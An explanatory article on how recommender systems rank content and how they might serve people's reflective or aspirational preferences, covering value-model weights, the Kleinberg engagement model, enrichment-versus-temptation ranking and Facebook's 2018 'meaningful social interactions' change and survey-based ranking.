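# Recommender systems that cultivate aspirational preferences

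## How a recommender ranks items, and the kinds of preference it can serve

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large set and decides the order in which a person sees them. The items may be posts, videos, songs, news articles, products or people to date. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon all use recommender systems.

Most recommenders rank items largely by how likely the person is to engage with them, that is, to click, like, share or keep watching. A smaller body of work aims instead at aspirational preferences, which are what people would want from a feed after thinking about it, or what they would like to come to care about.

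The first social media feeds did little ranking and put the newest post on top, which is easy to build and understand. But according to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, the amount of content grows exponentially and a user's free time does not, so newness becomes a steadily worse guide to what is worth seeing. People who want a wide audience also learn to post constantly to stay at the top. Platforms therefore moved to ranking posts.

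### The four stages of a feed

Companies keep most of the details secret, but the outline is well known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and repeatedly found the same four stages.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. Moderation usually happens once for all users, whereas the later stages depend on the user.

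The next step is candidate generation. The remaining pool is still too big to examine closely; the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) puts it at billions of items in some cases. The platform therefore uses a method that needs little computation to pick out about 500 items that might interest this person. On a service where people follow accounts, most candidates are new posts from those accounts. Other platforms often use a small, rough copy of the ranking model. This stage gets little attention in arguments about feeds, but it limits what a feed can show, because no ranking formula can promote an item that was filtered out before ranking.

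In the ranking stage, the system gives each candidate a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this person now, then sorts the list by score. Because it scores each item separately, the top ten may all concern the same political scandal. A re-ranking stage then adjusts the list as a whole. Instagram has added a penalty for successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many similar videos can appear close together.

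Outsiders can examine the feed of X, formerly Twitter, better than that of any other large platform because X has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline. Each time a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Unlike the four-stage outline, it filters posts both before and after scoring them. The audit also found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out of the release. Several of these gaps involve Grok, X's own language model, which now labels posts and influences their ranking. Mark Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is also working on merging language models with its recommenders.

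### The value model

The formula that produces the score is called the value model. Its main inputs are separate predictions of how likely a person is to like an item, comment on it, share it and so on. Machine-learning models trained on past behaviour make these predictions, largely from how similar people reacted to similar items. The value model multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.

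The philosopher Étienne Brown quotes a simplified version that Thorburn and colleagues devised. As Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives it, with Pr standing for "probability of":

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Dwell time is how long the person looks at the item. The formula comes without a unit for it, so take minutes.

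Ines, a hypothetical user, clicks on celebrity gossip most evenings and has meant for years to learn some astronomy. Two posts are candidates for the top of her feed, one about an actor's divorce and one explaining how to find Jupiter's moons with binoculars. The predictions below are invented.

| Term | Weight | Gossip: prediction | Gossip: points | Astronomy: prediction | Astronomy: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
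| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dwell time (minutes) | 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **1.84** | | **1.39** |

The gossip post ranks first, but the platform could reverse the order by changing one weight, even if nothing about Ines or the posts changed. If it decided that it had been rewarding dwell time too much and halved that weight from 4 to 2, the gossip post would drop to 0.64 and the astronomy post to 0.79. Doubling the clickbait penalty instead would put the gossip post at 0.84 and the astronomy post at 1.29.

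Neither change was meant to promote astronomy, though, and the formula has no term for what Ines would like to learn. If the gossip post had a more honest headline, its clickbait estimate would fall and it might well return to the top.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting how a user will react, which can be right or wrong, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Thorburn and colleagues list several ways of making that judgment. Some platforms favour one kind of engagement, as YouTube does with watch time. Facebook has personalised the weights to each user. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to search for the weights that best raise an overriding measure such as retention, which is whether people keep coming back over weeks or months. Weights also need upkeep, because if a designer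 makes the like button bigger, more people press it and each like becomes less informative.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth forty times a like"; Antipov, 2026) examines the weights X published in August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20, while "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will take the action, not the number of people who have taken it. X's developers had to add a note explaining this because many readers concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all.

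The weights also change over time. X's reply weight was 13.5 in the code it released in 2023. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running log of the code releases kept by a user named Mick, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026, and that of "not interested" had moved to −55.72. The penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 likes to about 79, even though its weight became more negative.

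Changing the weights also has limits because the formula is a sum, so enough of one thing can always make up for the lack of another. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Adjusting the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility sites and posts linking to reliable ones, and sometimes widened it. It worked better to add a gate that scaled down a post's score unless the system also predicted enough replies and quotes. This result comes from a simulation of an older algorithm, and it treats replies as a sign of thought, which they may not be. Still, it is a reason to consider the form of a value model's formula as well as its weights.

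Thorburn and colleagues state that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", and the three penalties in the simplified formula are examples of what else affects the score. Re-ranking also deliberately gives up some predicted engagement. X cuts the scores of further posts from an author who has already appeared, then moves posts around so that neighbours are less alike. People usually use "optimising for engagement" to mean that predicted engagement supplies most of the score, which is a fair description but leaves room for other terms. Much of the work on aspirational preferences proposes what those terms should be.

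### Four kinds of preference

A term that stands for what Ines wants needs a definition of "wants", and there are at least four to choose from.

Her *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from her behaviour. She opens gossip and scrolls past items about the planets, so the observer infers that she prefers gossip. An ordinary value model relies almost entirely on this kind of inference.

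Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants when asked, and it depends a good deal on the question. If an app asks her on the bus home what she is in the mood for, she may truthfully answer "something light".

Her *ideal preference* is what she says she would ideally want, as opposed to what she feels drawn to now. When asked what her feed would contain if it were the way she'd like it to be, she says mostly astronomy. This is a special kind of stated preference, since she is again answering a question, but the question is worded to get her to set aside what attracts her in the moment.

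Her *reflective preference* is the one she forms or confirms after considering her goals and values. She might think about how she spends her evenings and decide she wants to know the night sky well enough to show it to her daughter. She may also decide to keep some of the gossip, because she and her sister talk about it every Sunday. Reflective preferences can therefore include low pleasures, such as gossip, that people tend to leave out when asked for their ideals.

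"Aspirational preference" covers the last two and the aims of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, the effort to come to value something one does not yet fully value.

Ideal and reflective preferences are harder to collect than clicks, because a considered answer takes somebody's time, while a platform records billions of clicks with almost no effort. Behaviour is also some evidence of what people want. If Ines has said for ten years that she wants to learn astronomy but has never opened an article about it, a friend might reasonably wonder how much she wants to learn it.

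### Second-order desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Ines has first-order desires to read about the divorce and to find Jupiter. She also has a second-order desire to be drawn less to the divorce and more to Jupiter. Frankfurt's standard example is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug but wishes he didn't want it, and watches his own craving like a bystander.

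Brown bases an account of authenticity, or being true to oneself, partly on this idea. One component is volitional alignment, which means acting on the desires one endorses on reflection. Brown's example is a lawyer who took up law to please her parents and deeply wishes she were a painter. She wants to go to work enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire.

Brown argues that recommenders work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn from behaviour, and behaviour does not show which desires a person endorses. Suppose someone skips one video and then watches another for twelve seconds. Brown offers six readings of this. The viewer may like such videos and want more. The video may have caught the viewer's eye even though they have no view about which kind is better. It may have caught their eye even though they think it a waste of time and would rather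 have watched the one they skipped, or think both a waste of time and want a third kind. The viewer may have been watching out of hatred. Or they may not have been watching at all, because a spouse had started talking. The recommender records the same signal in every case. The economist Amartya Sen made the same point in the 1970s about inferring preferences from choices. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is savouring a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack.

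This is hard to dispute for a single view, but it weakens somewhat over months of data. Spouses don't interrupt every gossip clip, and a person who hates what she is watching will probably press "not interested" sooner or later. But more of the same data won't distinguish the watching Ines is glad of from the watching she regrets if the regret never affects what she does in the app.

Some actions do express second-order desires. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their own phone use. Without being paid to, 78 percent set limits that constrained them and kept them through the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. Setting a limit is informative behaviour because the person stops and decides. Brown's argument is therefore strongest against the signals that feeds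 mostly use, such as likes and watch time, which involve hardly any deciding.

The other component of Brown's account is self-understanding. People have to find out which desires they endorse before they can act on them, and suggestions from other people or from recommenders can help. The BBC journalist Ellie House came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix kept offering her series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". But an unexplained recommendation can also mislead. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman, Farah, whose feed fills with conservative religious content. The system chose the content based only on her London neighbourhood, but Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives.

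These two parts of authenticity can conflict. If House had received only the music she asked for, she would probably never have seen that playlist. A feed that followed Ines's instructions exactly would show her astronomy, but never something she has not yet thought of wanting. Brown thinks better design can reduce the conflict, for instance if the system tells users how they appear to resemble other people and asks whether they want more of the same. Even asking may influence what users want, since psychologists have found that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them.

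A recommender influences the behaviour it learns from. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects how they behave next. Lerman wants researchers to distinguish between behaviour, preference and value, and adds that exposure to the feed may reshape values as well. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving them.

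Anyone who builds a feed for Ines still has to decide which of her conflicting preferences to serve and whether the feed may change them. A feed full of gossip probably sustains her taste for gossip, and one that slips in star charts is meant to strengthen an interest she only half has. If both feeds change her, leaving her preferences alone may not be an option, and the builder has to ask instead which changes she could accept and who gets to choose them.

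## Why more engagement can leave people worse off

Suppose a platform wants its users to be happy but can't observe whether they are. It can observe how long they stay, so it treats longer sessions as a sign that people like what they see. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mathematically modeled such a platform in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* and found that its feed can get worse for users while engagement rises. They deliberately left out profit to see how much harm misunderstanding users can do by itself.

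They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips whenever a guest empties it, even if the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach.

### Two selves in one session

The model splits the user into two selves, as several older models in economics do. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use these names only as labels, without the additional meaning psychologists attach to them.

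Suppose Ines opens a video feed after dinner. Each item is worth v to her on average while she is still interested, and nothing after she loses interest. After each item, her interest continues with probability q. For every item she watches, she gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, such as talking to her daughter. After each item there is also a probability p that system 1 leads her to watch the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

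Her session has two phases. During the first she is still interested. She watches one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, and the sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q). System 1 makes no difference here because system 2 wants to go on anyway. The second phase begins when her interest has gone. If system 1 is quiet she leaves at once, but with probability p she watches an extra item, with probability p² a second extra item, and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Therefore:

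Mean session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Only the items in the first phase are worth anything to her, but she pays W for every item in both phases:

Net utility = v/(1 − q) − W × (mean session length)

Kleinberg and colleagues write the second formula in an equivalent form, (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). They also specify that if the result is negative, Ines does not open the app, so her session length and utility are both zero.

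In this table, q = 0.8, v = 1.5 and W = 1, and only the moreishness changes. The last two columns show what would happen if she did open the app.

| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | −1.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the session from 6 items to 9, while her utility falls from +1.5 to −1.5. The videos she wanted are as good as before, but she now watches four videos after she has stopped caring.

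But if Ines has a realistic idea of how her evenings go, the platform would never record that nine-item session. She breaks even at p ≈ 0.71, where the average session is 7.5 items, and above that she is better off not opening the app. She can't choose a shorter visit, because system 2 fully controls only whether she opens the app, and once she has lost interest system 1 decides when she leaves. An engineer who makes the feed a little more moreish each month would therefore see her sessions grow from 5 items to 7.5 and then see her stop using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero. They think this may explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

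But Ines will quit only if she foresees the loss. If she underestimates p, she will keep opening the app at p = 0.8 and lose 1.5 each time, and the platform will count her nine-item sessions as a success.

Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the platform had kept p at 0.5 and found videos that held her interest for 6.5 items instead of 5, she would also have watched 7.5 items, with a net utility of +2.25. A 7.5-item session could therefore have a net utility of 2.25 or zero, and the platform can't tell which from its length.

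### When engagement is a good guide

A platform can change p only indirectly, through features of its content such as the topic or the speed of the editing, and each change may also move q and v. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term content manifold for the set of combinations of p, q and v that a platform can reach with its available content. They compare some manifolds to junk food, where the things that make people eat more tend to be bad for them, and others to salad, where changes that make people eat more may well improve the salad.

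Suppose livelier editing makes videos both more moreish and more enjoyable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p, with q and W as before. Ines is then best off at p = 0.5, where she watches six items for a net utility of 3.5. With no moreishness, her net utility would be only 2.5, so banning everything tempting would leave her worse off than at p = 0.5. But a platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.86, where she watches almost 11 items and gains nothing.

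Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, as when a long series of tutorials replaces a short one that would have been enough. The second problem can arise even when system 1 doesn't influence people's choices.

Engagement is therefore a good guide if no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value. Suppose that p never exceeds α and that average value always stays within β of some v₀. If the system maximises engagement, the user loses at most 2β times the length of the session that would be best for her, plus α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α). If α = 0.05, β = 0.01, v₀ = 1.5 and her best session is five items long, she loses at most about 0.18 out of roughly 2.5. A library of recorded lectures might meet these conditions,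 but a feed of short videos seems very unlikely to.

A platform can't observe p directly, but it can look for clues. Autoplay gives system 2 fewer chances to step in, so if turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. It is also a bad sign if sessions get longer while the number of visitors falls. Surveys can provide some of the information that is missing from behaviour.

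The number of choices on the screen also matters. In an extension of the model, a person looks over several thumbnails and system 1 chooses the first one that appeals to it. If each thumbnail has a 20 percent chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent with three thumbnails and 89 percent with ten. More thumbnails help system 2 find something good, but they also reduce the chance that system 2 makes the choice.

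### Enrichment and temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with how long a person stays. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look instead at which item she picks. They give each item two scores for each person. Enrichment is the value she gets from consuming it, and temptation is its pull on her regardless of that value. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

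Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and differs from person to person. When λ is low, temptation mostly determines the user's choice. She also always has an outside option, which is anything she could do instead of using the platform. The scores below are invented, with λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
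| Two-hour astronomy lecture | 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Lively ten-minute film about Jupiter's moons | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Gossip on another app (the outside option) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Gossip clip on this platform | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |

If the platform recommends the most enriching item, the lecture, Ines goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the ten-minute film, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the film and the gossip clip, she picks the clip and gets 1. Adding the clip lowers her enrichment by 5, whereas in standard models of choice an extra recommendation can't leave people worse off because they can ignore it.

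One of the three researchers had an experience like this with Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post. The researcher first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually saw the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues therefore try to maximise the enrichment people consume. For each item, their rule multiplies the item's enrichment by the probability that the person will choose it, then adds the average enrichment of her outside options multiplied by the probability that she won't. The platform recommends the item with the highest total. They prove that applying this rule separately in each round is also the best plan over many rounds, provided the platform knows everything except which outside option the person has at that moment. If a student ought to be revising for an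 exam, the rule may recommend something dull enough to send the student back to work. A company that depends on advertising would have little reason to adopt such a rule.

A real platform would have to estimate all these scores. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing ratings with choices, on the assumption that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they pick it. They first tried the method on 1,000 simulated users, and their rule beat every alternative they tested. When the outside options were tempting but worthless, ranking by predicted clicks did better than ranking by enrichment alone. They explain that tempting content such as cat videos at least keeps people away from outside options such as online gambling.

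Anwar and colleagues then used MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million ratings that about 201,000 people gave to 87,500 films. It doesn't record which films a service recommended or which recommendations people turned down, so they had to simulate both. They sampled 25 ratings per user, treated each as a choice, and used films outside the sampled catalogue as outside options. They also assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment. After fitting the model to this data, they simulated the fitted users' film choices for 50 rounds. Their rule again produced more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks.

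The ratings in this test are real, but the choices come from simulated people who follow the same formula the rule was designed for. The rule should help real people if they choose this way, but the test can't show that they do. The model also suits YouTube and Netflix better than Instagram or X, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

Discouraging use can also go too far. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose behaviour is part habit and part planning. It pairs a module that earns rewards when users accept recommendations with one that earns rewards when users stay away and loses them when sessions run long. The pair reduced addiction-like behaviour, defined as choosing short-term rewards too often, but in the first version many users eventually left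 the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use. The simulated environment was very simple.

### Inferring utility from return visits

If behaviour during a session reflects both impulse and value, the pattern of return visits may separate the two. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) start from the intuition that a gripping but empty session may bring a person back soon afterwards, while a useful one keeps bringing her back for much longer. They also object to how Kleinberg and colleagues model quitting, where a user either comes or stays away. In the Meta model, the rate of visits rises and falls gradually, so a platform could notice that it is serving someone badly before she leaves.

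Their tool is a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are visits, and s is the time since a given past visit:

Visit rate = base rate + the sum, over past visits, of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The first term in the brackets is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of utility. a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of further visits each is expected to trigger, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which each fades. The crucial assumption is that impulse fades faster. In most of the tests, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If the unit of time is a day, one day after a visit the impulse term has fallen to about 2 percent of its initial strength and the utility term to about 37 percent.

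Because a₁ and a₂ depend on what the person saw during the visit, the system can learn which content has which effect. If Ines's gossip evenings bring her back within hours but have no effect after that, while her astronomy evenings still make a visit more likely three days later, the method estimates a higher utility for astronomy. The platform then ranks content by estimated utility and ignores the impulse estimate.

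Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate the effects of impulse and utility. The effects must fade at different speeds; in tests where the speeds were equal, the estimates of a person's two sets of tastes were badly wrong. What a person sees must also not depend on the timing of her earlier visits, which will be hard to ensure because real recommenders retrain constantly on behaviour. On synthetic data, the method reached the highest utility possible, while ranking by engagement could lose almost half of it when impulse and utility were even slightly misaligned. Because the model itself generated the data, these tests show that the estimation works but are not evidence that people behave this way.

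The assumption about fading is doubtful because habits can last for years. The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back whatever their visits are like. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports severe addiction patterns in large-scale data on short-video users and suggests that a company could use the same mechanisms to schedule content so that adults keep returning without burning out. If Ines opened the app every night for a year out of habit, the method might well rate gossip as very good for her.

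Agarwal and colleagues accept that some people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They cite evidence that utility and retention are generally correlated, and expect their estimates to measure utility better than engagement does on average. That is plausible, but the exceptions are likely to be compulsive users, who have the most to lose. They also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, since a platform could do that by making sessions more moreish.

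### Popular and niche items

A feed can serve people badly even if nothing on it tempts anyone. Imagine a service with 100 users who always pick whatever is best for them. Eighty of them value a popular drama at 2 and a documentary about telescopes at 0.5. The other 20 value the drama at 1.2 and the documentary at 5. Everyone values doing something else at 1.

If the service shows only the drama, all 100 people watch it, because even the 20 slightly prefer it to doing something else. Their total gain over doing something else is 80 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 84. If the service shows each person the right programme, the total gain rises to 80 × 1 + 20 × 4 = 160, but the number of viewers is still 100. A system that maximises engagement therefore can't improve its result by showing anything other than the drama. It will also keep collecting data that make the 20 look like fans of drama.

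The remedy is to show new users a mixture of popular and niche items, see what they choose, and personalise after that. At the start, a slot that goes to the documentary can't go to a second popular drama, so some of the 80 may find nothing they like and leave. That risk is easier to justify for a service that plans months ahead, because the 20 have more reason to stay once the service has found out what they like.

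The 20 could also try to signal their tastes through what they watch. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who try to steer an algorithm this way. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open an item and system 1 decides how long to stay with it. Suppose Ines spends ten minutes on a gossip clip once she opens it, and four on an astronomy clip. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will favour gossip unless she opens fewer than 40 percent of the gossip clips it offers. Each time she refuses one, she gives up whatever she would have enjoyed in it, and the effort is worthwhile only if she is thinking far enough ahead. Steering is even harder when other users want what the algorithm shows by default, because she has to distinguish herself from them. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as one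 more click to express strong disinterest, makes steering considerably easier.

### Is the patient self the real one?

All of these repairs except the mixture of popular and niche items take one side in a conflict within the person. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. This is an assumption of the model, so the model's results can't support it.

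There is good evidence that the conflict exists. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a study in which people reported failing to resist media use 76 percent of the time, the highest failure rate of any temptation in the study. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, people kept limits on their phones for weeks, which suggests that the wish to cut down lasts.

It is harder to show that a recommender should always favor the patient self over the impulsive one. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the outset between their system and one based on engagement, and argue that users would always choose theirs. But in a model with two selves, the forward-looking self makes that choice. The impulsive self has no say in it, so the choice is weak evidence that the patient self should always be favored.

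The two selves may not be separate parts of the mind, either. According to *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), the account of self-control with the strongest recent support from neuroscience is value-based choice, in which a person weighs the options in a single process. The choice score of Anwar and colleagues is closer to this account, because a single sum determines the choice. They take no position on what enrichment consists of, but someone still has to decide what counts as enrichment and what as temptation.

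Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee that a desire is one's own, as the career of Brown's unhappy lawyer shows. Shirali gives a more everyday example of a person who wants a favourite singer's songs while relaxing but finds them distracting while working and wants calm music instead. Shirali therefore attaches preferences to a session, so that the same person can be a different type of user later in the day. *SwitchTube* offers some support from real use. Its users could switch between versions of YouTube with and without its usual temptations, and the study identified four kinds of situation in which switching helped.

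These objections leave most of the two-selves model intact if "system 2" simply means what Ines would endorse on reflection, which may include half an hour of gossip before she rings her sister. The extra items still count against the feed, because she watches them after she has already got what she opened it for.

All these models treat what a person values as fixed, which is a harder problem for recommenders meant to cultivate new preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues leave changes such as habit formation to future work. Ines gets little out of astronomy now, partly because she knows so little about it, and a system that served her patient self as it is today might reasonably show her something else.

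## Ranking by surveys: time well spent and worth your time

A platform can't tell from session length whether people are glad they stayed, so Facebook, Instagram and YouTube ask them, usually with one question about one post. The idea owes much to a campaign called Time Well Spent. Facebook adopted the campaign's language when it overhauled its News Feed in 2018, but it did not rank posts by what people said in surveys.

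### The campaign and Facebook's response

In 2013 Tristan Harris, then at Google, gave a presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which went viral inside the company. Quartz's *Technology’s “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning* recounts his warning that small design elements such as push notifications and infinite scroll could become massive distractions at scale. The Time Well Spent campaign grew out of that presentation. Salon's *A social conscience for the tech industry* (2017) credits Joe Edelman, another leader of the campaign, with coining the phrase.

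As well as a slogan, the campaigners had a measure in mind, modelled on that of Couchsurfing, a site where travellers find hosts who will put them up for free. According to the Garrison Institute, the company used members' ratings to estimate how many good hours they had spent together, then subtracted the hours they had spent on the website arranging the stay. If a guest and a host enjoy ten hours together after two hours of messages, the score is eight. Time on the site lowers the score, although most companies would treat it as a sign of success.

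In *Hard Questions*, published shortly before the overhaul, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as exchanging messages with friends. They cited an experiment that randomly assigned students to spend ten minutes either reading Facebook or posting and chatting with friends on it. The readers were in a worse mood than the others by the end of the day. Some of their other evidence was only correlational.

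In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent" (Bonnington, 2018). Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook's new ranking would give priority to posts predicted to start conversations and "meaningful interactions" between people. The company called the new goal meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

MSI therefore changed which kinds of engagement counted most. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, describes the internal point system, which The Wall Street Journal later obtained. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how close the two people were. Suppose a post about Jupiter gets 60 likes and one long comment, and a post about a celebrity's divorce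 gets ten likes and eight long comments. Before any multipliers, the Jupiter post earns 90 points and the divorce post earns 250. The divorce post would earn the same 250 points if all eight comments were insults.

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Zuckerberg accurately presented the change as a sacrifice of time spent on the site, but it was also an attempt to raise other kinds of engagement.

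### What the 2018 change did

At the end of January 2018, Facebook said that time on the site had fallen by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5 percent, according to Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*. Hagey and Horwitz found internal memos about tests that August, which also showed less time on the site, along with a slower decline in comments and mostly better daily user numbers.

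The extra comments often came from arguments. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them hostile, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals struggled to reach people. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the algorithm. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip. Engagement in early 2019 was 50 percent higher than in 2018, divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen, and "angry" was the top reaction to political stories. Nieman Lab acknowledged that some of this might have happened without the new ranking, but Facebook's own data scientists also blamed the ranking's heavy weight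 on reshares.

They proposed fixes, including removing the boost for posts that the system expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health content in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg declined to extend it widely if it meant a material loss of MSI. The company had introduced MSI as a stand-in for well-being but was now protecting it as a goal in itself.

MSI had a small effect on how people felt about Facebook. The best collection of evidence is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a one-day workshop with staff from seven major platforms and on public and leaked documents. In a 2018 comparison with a holdout group that Facebook kept on the older ranking, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. Yet when Facebook surveyed users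 repeatedly that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Both findings can be true, because satisfaction can rise slightly on average while many people become less satisfied.

Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being.

### Why well-being hardly moves

User-level surveys ask about a person's overall experience or attitudes, such as their well-being or their satisfaction with a whole platform. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures, such as well-being and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is two points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of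 a point.

Facebook's survey was large enough to find an effect smaller than that. If half of the 100,000 people had the new ranking and half the old, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. MSI therefore probably had very little effect on the average person's well-being within six months.

This is weaker evidence about Facebook's effect on everybody. A tiny average effect can include a larger effect on a few people; a 1 percent change overall could be 10 percent for a tenth of users and nothing for the rest. A holdout also compares people within the same network. In Poland, people still on the old ranking could see the posts that the parties had made nastier to suit the new ranking, so the comparison would miss much of that harm.

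Answers to narrower questions change more when a platform changes, and one platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". Meta has regularly asked people whether they experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and similar problems in the past seven days. In one experiment, changes to Instagram made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 percent, while general well-being stayed the same.

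### How an answer becomes part of a ranking

An item-level survey is narrower still, because it asks about one item. In spring 2019, Facebook began asking people whether individual posts were worth their time. That May, Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that the answers would affect the ranking of links. Facebook extended this to photos and videos in August. It also asked people which friends they were closest to and how much particular groups mattered to them. Edelman describes Time Well Spent as a family of survey-based metrics that led directly to changes in News Feed ranking. That description fits these surveys much better than it fits MSI.

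In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), Gupta announced tests of more survey questions, including whether people found a post inspirational. Engagement remained one of many ranking signals.

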